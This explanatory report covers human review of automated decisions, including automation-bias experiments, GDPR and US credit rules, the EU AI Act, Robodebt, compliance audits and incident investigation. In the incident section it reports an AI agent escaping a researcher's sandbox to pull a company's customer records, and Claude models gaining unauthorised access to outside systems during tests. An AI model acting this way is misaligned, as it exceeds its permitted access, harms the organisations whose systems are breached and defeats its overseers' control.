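Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a program rates an applicant as high-risk because of a missed payment, but the file contains a letter from the creditor admitting that the payment arrived on time. An officer might read the letter and still confirm the refusal, assuming that the program's rating already reflected the letter.

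Rubber-stamping means approving decisions without really reviewing them. Automation bias and workload can both lead to it. An officer who must confirm 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Habit also contributes, as it probably did when Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with one click.

Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from approval rates. If the program is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of its decisions, and a reviewer who never opens a file will approve 100%. The FSB suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, but over a few dozen cases a careful reviewer could easily have the same record.

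Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that when a person makes the final decision on an AI system's advice, the regulated firm remains responsible for using training and internal processes to prevent rubber-stamping.

### Experiments with reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory program (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

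The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They measured how well the applicants worked by having them add up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and how reliably they repaid money by lending them a small sum, tripling it and letting them choose how much to return.

The researchers then trained two kinds of program to predict the results. A "fair" program used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" program also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

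Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Of the professionals, 460 worked without a program, 474 saw the fair program's recommendations and 477 saw the generic program's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without a program tended to favour women. Those who used the fair program showed no such preference, while those who used the generic one discriminated against women and against Italians.

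However, a companion paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that even when the program graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

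That should not reassure anyone who relies on human review as a safeguard. A reviewer adds protection by rejecting bad advice more often than good advice, and these professionals did not. They overrode the programs partly to suit their own preferences, including for applicants of their own nationality.

The stakes were only a few euros, so bank staff might take more care with real loans. But 12 choices are too few to make anyone tired or bored, and real reviewers may face hundreds of files a day.

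Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found much stronger deference to AI in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants chose candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group up to 90% of the time. The candidates had similar qualifications, which probably gave participants little reason to disagree with the AI.

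Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched group stereotypes. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory investigations of childcare benefits had recently made them more alert.

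### How to improve review

An organisation can arrange reviews better than these experiments did, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the program's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar designs with 199 people, and found that the designs reduced overreliance on AI more than simply showing people an explanation did. Participants least liked the designs that worked best, so staff may try to get round them.

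Reviewers also need to know when they should override the system. In follow-up interviews, the professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on this. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. A bank that wants officers to overturn discriminatory refusals should therefore tell them so in writing, and say that this applies even when it costs the bank money.

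The FSB suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions, which requires a way to measure it. A bank could add files with known errors to the review queue, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If an officer catches only 10 of 50 planted errors, the bank knows that the review is weak, whatever the approval rate.

Selective review gives people more time for the cases that need it. A study of lending by HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found human judgement especially important in ambiguous cases. Suppose a bank's program makes 50,000 decisions a year, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the bank has about 1,670 hours for review. Reviewing every decision would allow about two minutes for each.

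| | Review everything | Review the least certain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Time for each | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Errors among them | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share of those errors caught | 20% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 200 | 420 |

On these invented figures, selective review catches more than twice as many errors in the same time. But it depends on the program's confidence being low when it is wrong. The other 400 errors are in cases where its confidence was high, so no reviewer sees them. If a fault makes the program wrong with high confidence about everyone in one group, selective review may miss the whole group, so the bank should also review a random sample.

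### Challenges under the GDPR

A person who challenges a decision knows their own circumstances and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But few people object to a decision in their favour, so appeals will not uncover loans that a bank should have refused. An appeal also happens only if someone knows that something went wrong. In the £9,400 fraud, that would probably be the real supplier, complaining that nobody had paid its invoice.

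The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one of the best-known rights to challenge an automated decision. In principle, Article 22 prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example.

The prohibition does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

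Companies could seemingly avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm each one. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left unprotected, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a bank employee makes the lending decision but nearly always follows the score.

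*Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, cites the SCHUFA ruling as linking fairness to human intervention, and treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. This helps explain why a hearing can matter even when a score is statistically sound. For example, an applicant may want to say that they missed all three payments during a month in hospital.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with explanations. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

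The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

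These rights help a person argue against a decision, but they do not guarantee a different one; an employee who reconsiders a refused loan, for example, may refuse it again.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so in the UK, too, a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps should still count as solely automated.

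### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender's adverse action notice must contain either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can request them within 60 days and receive them within 30.

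The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how lenders must notify applicants of credit decisions. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The reasons it gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. Regulation B itself rules out vague reasons, such as failing to reach a qualifying score.

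One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who just passed. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Income | 50 | 45 | None |
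| Total | 140 | 205 | |

The lender would probably give the first two factors as its main reasons. It could write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining why residence matters. The applicant might not learn how many points they lost on each factor. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.

If an applicant passes the automated scoring but a lending officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's own review of the file. Copying reasons from the program's output does not meet this requirement.

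The notice is most useful when the lender relied on a wrong fact. An applicant who is refused for "payment history" but has never missed a payment can dispute the record with the credit bureau and apply again. But Regulation B does not entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider the refusal, whereas the GDPR often does.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on lenders that use algorithms, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). One circular had stated that a lender could not use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for failing to give reasons. The duty to give specific reasons did not depend on the circulars, so it remained in force.

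A larger change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to its page *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under this test, a practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB now considers that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims.

The CFPB's new rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026 and left adverse action notices unchanged, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The Center, which represents consumers' interests, strongly opposes the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn it.

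Suppose a lender's use of "length of residence" unintentionally excludes recent immigrants far more often than other applicants. A refused applicant will still learn from the notice that length of residence counted, but under the new Regulation B can no longer use the effects test to argue that the factor is unlawful. The NCLC notes that courts may still reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, and that similar claims remain possible under some state laws and, for home loans, the Fair Housing Act.

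### Articles 14 and 86 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because professionals who were warned about discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not reject the generic program more often than the fair one.

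Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives a refused applicant no right to demand a review, but Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, this right also covers decisions in which a human takes part, so it includes cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

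The rules on high-risk AI systems, including Article 14, will apply later than originally planned. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of July's amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

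The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amendments did not postpone the article itself, so its original date of 2 August 2026 appears to stand. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a refused applicant would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

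| Rule | What the person can learn | What the person can do about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | How the organisation used their data to reach the result | Often obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| US adverse action notice | The principal reasons for the refusal | Correct wrong data and reapply, or sue if the lender broke the law |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing directly | Nothing directly, although the organisation's own staff can override the system |
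| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Use the explanation in a challenge under another law |

### Lawful, accurate and well-explained decisions

A decision is lawful if the organisation had the power to make it and followed the rules. It is accurate if the facts and calculations behind it are right, and well explained if the person it affects can understand the real reasons for it. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another.

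Suppose a lender refuses an applicant because her credit record shows a default by someone else with the same name. The decision was inaccurate, even though the lender may have acted lawfully and given a clear and truthful reason. Another lender might predict defaults more accurately by using applicants' ethnic origin, but that would be unlawful. A third might refuse a loan lawfully and accurately, but explain the decision so badly that the applicant learns nothing.

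Reed and colleagues also note that a system built on a large language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning when asked, but that this account may not match how it reached the decision. A lender that copied such an account into an adverse action notice could easily give reasons that played no part in the refusal. The lender would need to test the account, for example by changing the applicant's income and checking whether the decision changes.

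### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why lawfulness needs a separate check. From 2015 to 2019, the government used automated data matching to recover welfare payments. The software compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person did not supply further evidence, it divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

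In a simplified example, a woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly claims benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 by the end of the year. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the rules reduce benefits by 50 cents for each dollar above A$200 a fortnight, she appears to have received A$400 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The government demands A$5,200 that she does not owe.

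The legal problem was that Australian law based entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average does not show. An employee who checked the arithmetic would still have found no mistake, and a letter could have explained the method clearly even so. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that it had no valid basis for her debt, and the Federal Court made a declaration confirming this.

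The scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76bn from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751m of it. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112m in compensation, including legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475m in compensation.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. The Commission found that the proposal put to ministers in 2015 did not disclose this.

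An earlier review by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, looked mainly at accuracy and administration. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the debts were accurate given the information the agency held, but did not settle whether the agency could lawfully rely on averaging. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

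From March 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals set aside individual debts on the legal ground that averaged income did not prove the person owed anything. The agency accepted these rulings for the people concerned and did not appeal. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other recipients and their lawyers had no public ruling to cite, and the agency went on using income averaging for more than two years.

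## Compliance reviews and audits

In a compliance review, staff choose which decisions to examine and check them against the organisation's legal duties and its own rules. This lets them find mistakes that appeals miss because nobody challenged the decision.

### How a review works

A compliance review of the purchasing agent starts with a list of the company's obligations. If staff leave one out, the rest of the review will probably miss it too. A review that tested only Robodebt's arithmetic would have passed the scheme, even though it broke the law by not assessing income fortnight by fortnight.

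The reviewers then match each obligation to a control and decide how to test it.

| Obligation | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Pay nobody on a sanctions list | Software screens every supplier | Enter a listed name and see whether the software stops it |
| Pay only what management has authorised | The payment system rejects unapproved suppliers and amounts above £10,000 | Attempt a payment of £10,001 |
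| Confirm new bank details by telephone | Accounts staff call the supplier before changing the record | Compare a sample of changes with the call records |
| Keep accurate records of payments | The system stores the invoice, the order and the agent's identity | Trace a sample of payments back to their orders |

An obligation with no matching control is already a finding. At this stage, the bank that made the 52% loan would have discovered that it had no check on borrowers' debts.

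Next, the reviewers read documents such as policies, approvals and records of changes to the agent's settings. They then test a sample of real cases and report the exceptions, meaning cases where a control did not work as intended. If 8 of 60 changes to bank details have no call record, the reviewers need to find out whether staff skipped the calls or made them without recording them.

Finally, someone has to check that problems are fixed. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging each problem, its root cause, the corrective action and the results of a follow-up test. Without that test, a manager might close the finding after only rewriting the telephone procedure.

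### Design and operating effectiveness

Reviewers have to test a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the problem when people follow it, and it has operating effectiveness if it worked in practice over a period.

Suppose the company's rule tells staff to telephone a supplier before changing its bank details, but lets them use the number in the email that asks for the change. A fraudster who sent the email can then answer the call. Staff could follow this rule every time and still let the £9,400 fraud through, so the design is at fault. Requiring a number from an old invoice is a much better design, but it does no good on days when staff are too busy to call.

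Operating effectiveness is harder to establish for an AI agent because its underlying model may change during the audit period. If the model is updated on 1 June, a sample of payments from January to May is weak evidence of how the agent handles payments in July.

COSO, a committee of five American accounting, finance and auditing bodies, commissioned guidance from Emett and colleagues on internal controls for generative AI. The committee released it on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance keeps the five components of COSO's 2013 framework, which many companies already use to organise their internal controls, and applies them to eight things generative AI can do, such as extracting data, processing transactions and carrying out tasks as an agent.

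One of its examples is an agent that matches accounting records and posts the matches automatically. The agent may post only when its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a new sample afterwards.

The more a company relies on an AI agent, the more evidence it needs to keep about the agent. If a manager approves the agent's matches after looking only at its output, the company is relying on the AI as evidence that its control works. Emett and colleagues say the company should record the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chose its samples, and show how it resolved exceptions. If an employee repeats the matching for a sample, the company can keep less evidence about the AI.

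They also expect companies to increasingly judge AI controls by tolerances, such as a maximum error rate, instead of pass or fail. That is realistic for software that will always make some mistakes, though an overall tolerance does not authorise any individual payment.

### Compliance testing and internal audit

Internal auditors can test the same controls as compliance staff, and they also check whether the compliance staff's own work is reliable.

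For the purchasing agent, the auditors might repeat 15 of the compliance team's 60 tests to see whether the results match. They should also check how the team selected the 60 payments. If the team drew them from a list that left out payments made by sub-agents, its conclusion could be wrong even if every test was correct. The auditors report to the board, so they can tell it if a compliance team is too small or too close to the managers it reviews.

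### What a sample can miss

If a share *p* of all actions is improper, a random sample of *n* actions will miss every improper one with a probability of about:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share improper | Sample size | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5% |
| 1% | 60 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% |

A sample of about 60 is therefore likely to reveal a control that fails one time in 20, but it will probably miss rarer failures. If 24 of the agent's 24,000 payments are improper, reviewers who test 60 will most likely find none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to test nearly 3,000, which would take about 500 hours at ten minutes each.

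Even if all 60 payments are clean, the improper share could plausibly be close to 5%, or nearly 1,200 payments a year.

The formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every improper payment in the sample. If reviewers recognise only half of them, the chance that a sample of 59 misses a problem affecting 5% of payments rises from 5% to 22%. The £9,400 payment would be easy to overlook because it matched the company's records.

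Reviewers have a better chance of finding improper payments if they sample where they expect problems. Suppose 400 of the year's payments went to accounts whose details had changed in the previous month, and those 400 include 20 of the year's 24 improper payments. A random sample of 59 from the 400 has only about a 4% chance of missing all 20. The other four improper payments are outside this group, so reviewers should still test some of the remaining payments.

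The same reasoning applies to different kinds of input. In another example from Emett and colleagues, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean digital files but much less accurate on scanned faxes. A small random sample might contain few faxes, so reviewers would learn more by testing each type of document separately.

### Testing every action

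Software can check all 24,000 payments overnight, which removes the risk of an unlucky sample. It can find every payment above £10,000, every repeated invoice number and every payment without a purchase order.

However, it can apply only the rules it has been given. The £9,400 payment breaks none of the rules in the previous paragraph if the fraudster copied a genuine order number. A rule that flags payments to recently changed accounts would catch it, but an employee would still have to phone the supplier.

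A company can also have another AI model review the payments. This model might flag something suspicious that no rule covers, such as an invoice written in an unusual style. In a response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, the vendor Certavixx Technologies warns that such a reviewer should not share models, data or other dependencies with the system it checks. Otherwise both may misjudge the same payments. A sensible arrangement is to test every payment against the written rules and have people examine a smaller sample for problems the rules leave out.

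### What American prosecutors ask

The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors decide whether to charge a company suspected of a crime, what penalty to seek and what compliance duties to include in a settlement. Prosecutors consider whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They assess the programme as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so improvements made in between can count in the company's favour.

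The September 2024 update added detailed questions on AI. Prosecutors may ask how a company assesses the effect of AI on its ability to obey criminal law, and what stops insiders from misusing it. They may also ask whether controls limit the AI to its intended purposes, what standard of human decision-making the company uses to judge it, and how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values.

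In March, *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) still advised companies on the 2024 version. On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026).

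Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the new nine-page memo creates no legal obligations. Companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, which tools they use to track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. Neither technical permissions nor an instruction to "follow the law" is enough on its own to show that a programme is effective. A company that had only told its AI purchasing agent to "make no illegal payments" would therefore struggle to show that its programme works.

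Unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make the company criminally liable. According to Smalley, prosecutors will consider wilful participation and wilful blindness, and they may give credit to a risk-based programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Although the investigation starts from particular acts, the credit depends on the programme, so prosecutors might treat a company leniently over a payment that clearly should never have been made.

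### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls. The organisation decides which apply and explains any omissions.

The organisation can hire an independent certifier, which first reviews its documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

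A certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation had a working management system within a stated scope when the certifier visited. The scope may be narrow. A software supplier could certify the department that builds its chatbot and leave out the one that builds its payment agent. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model, and the certifier does not decide whether particular outputs were right or lawful.

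Certificates are still useful to a customer that cannot inspect its supplier's model. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to acknowledge certifications and audit documents as one way to narrow this information gap. A bank that receives a certificate should at least ask for its scope and a list of the controls the supplier left out.

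### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers to get an independent bias audit every year for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes testing for disparate impact, meaning that a tool disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to.

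The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each group, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In an invented example, the tool's impact ratio for women is 0.85.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 200 | 170 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 17% |
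| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.85 |

American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, under the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. By contrast, amendments to Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

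*Null Compliance (2024)* describes an early test of compliance with the New York law. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and counted 18 employers with audit reports, 13 with notices to candidates, and 11 with both.

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if it gives the software's output enough weight, and each employer judges this for itself. Two employers could use the same tool and only one of them need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption.

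In the published results, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers with poor results have a good reason to withhold them, since a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those were for indigenous people.

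The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

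The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the count of 17 problems leaves out employers that published none, and the worst offenders may well be among them. The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had identified.

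### Why a group ratio cannot settle one applicant's case

In the example above, the women's ratio of 0.85 passes the four-fifths rule. Suppose the tool rejected one of the 830 unsuccessful women because it misread her maternity leave as two years of unemployment. An auditor who checked only the ratio would not detect that her rejection was a mistake.

Conversely, if the tool had selected only 120 women, the ratio would be 0.60, which would justify an investigation. But a particular woman might still have been rejected because she lacked a licence the job legally requires.

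The ratio depends only on how many people the tool selects from each group. If the tool replaced the best-qualified woman on its shortlist with the least-qualified woman in the pool, the ratio would stay at 0.85. The figures may not come from the employer, because the city's rules let employers pool data with others that use the same tool.

One commenter in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias. An impact ratio can show that a tool deserves a closer look, but to judge an individual rejection, someone has to compare the applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements and find out how the tool used those qualifications.

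### Paperwork and proportion

Certavixx, a vendor with an interest in the matter, argues that a firm can comply on paper while its controls fail in practice. It says policies and committee minutes do not let a supervisor test whether a control worked when a particular decision was made, and it wants firms to keep traceable, time-stamped evidence for important AI systems. New York's experience supports this argument. Employers there had to publish documents, and the city's reviewers missed most of the possible problems in the ones they read.

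GFMA worries more about unnecessary work. It wants rules to remain proportionate and based on principles, so that firms can use their existing controls and do less documentation and validation for low-risk uses. It also objects to manual review steps that add no value, and suggests that automated monitoring may work better for internal productivity tools. GFMA is an interested party too, because its members would bear the cost of stricter rules. But its objection is a good one, since requiring a manager to sign off on every AI-drafted meeting summary would use up time and encourage rubber-stamping.

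The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Certavixx also wants controls to vary with a system's authority and the harm it could cause. The same AI model might need little evidence when it drafts research notes but a great deal when it makes payments. Emett and colleagues describe the aim of documentation as "traceability, not paperwork".

Broad principles let a firm choose its own evidence, and it may choose whatever is easiest to produce. For systems that can move money or refuse someone a job, a supervisor could instead pick 20 past actions and require the firm to show what information the system had at the time, which rule allowed each action, and who had approved the rule. A firm with good records could do this in a day or two, but a firm without them would struggle even if it had a long policy manual.

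## Incident investigations: deciding afterwards whether an action should have been allowed

An incident investigation starts with an event that someone has already noticed, such as a missing payment or a deleted database, and works back to its causes. Investigators can examine one action in far more detail than a compliance reviewer with 60 payments to test. But they know how the action turned out, which makes it harder to judge fairly.

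### Detection and containment

The company might discover the £9,400 fraud four weeks late, when the real supplier asks why its invoice hasn't been paid. To contain the damage, the company then has to ask its bank to try to recover the money and stop the agent from paying any recently changed account, because the fraudster may have altered other records. Staff should save the agent's logs and settings before restarting or updating it, since doing either may destroy the evidence of what it did.

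Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that an AI agent first got into an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company, on 25 October 2026. On 30 October it retrieved records in bulk. Staff noticed the unusual number of queries that day and quickly removed public access to the tool, but the agent had already had access for five days. WorkOS disclosed the incident on 2 November. On 6 November it said that, according to a researcher who had come forward, the agent had escaped from a security test and nobody had meant it to touch WorkOS.

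Some incidents set off no alarm, so an organisation has to search for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the AI company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access, which included a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a useful check because Claude had helped to search for its own incidents.

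### The timeline and the causes

Investigators next build a timeline, preferably from records that the people and software involved could not have changed. The timeline below, for the £9,400 payment, is invented.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 10:14 | The fraudster emails new bank details | Mail server |
| 2 March, 11:02 | A clerk changes the supplier's record without telephoning | Supplier database and telephone records |
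| 3 March, 09:30 | The agent reads an invoice and requests a £9,400 payment | Agent's log |
| 3 March, 09:30 | The payment system confirms the supplier and the limit, and pays | Payment log |
| 30 March, 14:20 | The real supplier complains | Email |

To find the causes, investigators keep asking why each event was possible. The agent paid the wrong account because the supplier's record was wrong. The record was wrong because the clerk skipped the telephone call. The clerk could skip it because the database let one person save a change, although the company's rules required two. Correcting any of these faults might have prevented the loss, so naming only one cause would be misleading.

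Cause analysis helps the company prevent another loss, but it does not establish who was allowed to do what. The agent's payment helped cause the loss, even though it was within the agent's limits. The clerk's change of bank details was unauthorized because the rules required a call and a colleague's approval. Investigators therefore need to decide separately whether each important action was authorized.

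### Three possible findings

Suppose a hotel chain lets an AI agent refund guests up to £200.

If the agent refunds £350, it has exceeded its authority, even if the guest deserved the money. The investigators should find out why the payment system accepted the amount.

Suppose the agent refunds £150 for a stay just after opening a record showing that the hotel had already refunded it. The agent acted within its authority but made the wrong decision on the information available. A lower refund limit would not fix this, but the chain could add a check for earlier refunds.

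If a hotel confirms that a guest's room flooded, a £150 refund is reasonable. The guest's bank might later reverse the original charge too, so the guest gets the money twice. The refund has turned out badly, but the hotel chain may sensibly change nothing, because extra approvals would delay thousands of genuine refunds.

The finding on the £9,400 payment depends on what the agent could see. If the supplier's record showed that the account had changed the day before, and the company had told the agent to query recent changes, the payment was wrong on the information available. If the agent saw only an account number, the payment was reasonable.

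Investigators should compare an action with what the responsible person had allowed, which may be less than the software would accept. An agent told not to touch a database exceeds its authority by deleting it, even if the agent's password works.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how it affects judgements of blame. They gave participants evidence about whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who decided in advance, 24% thought the precaution justified. Of those who considered similar evidence after learning that a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

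The two groups answered slightly different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But the group that knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. Another group received an instruction designed to counter hindsight bias, and the instruction made no significant difference. A company should therefore not expect a warning to keep its investigators fair.

It would be better to have someone judge the action without knowing the result. The company could put the £9,400 payment among 19 ordinary ones, show a reviewer only what the agent could see at 09:30 on 3 March, and ask which payments they would stop. If the reviewer approves all 20, the agent's decision was probably reasonable. Several reviewers would give a more reliable answer than one.

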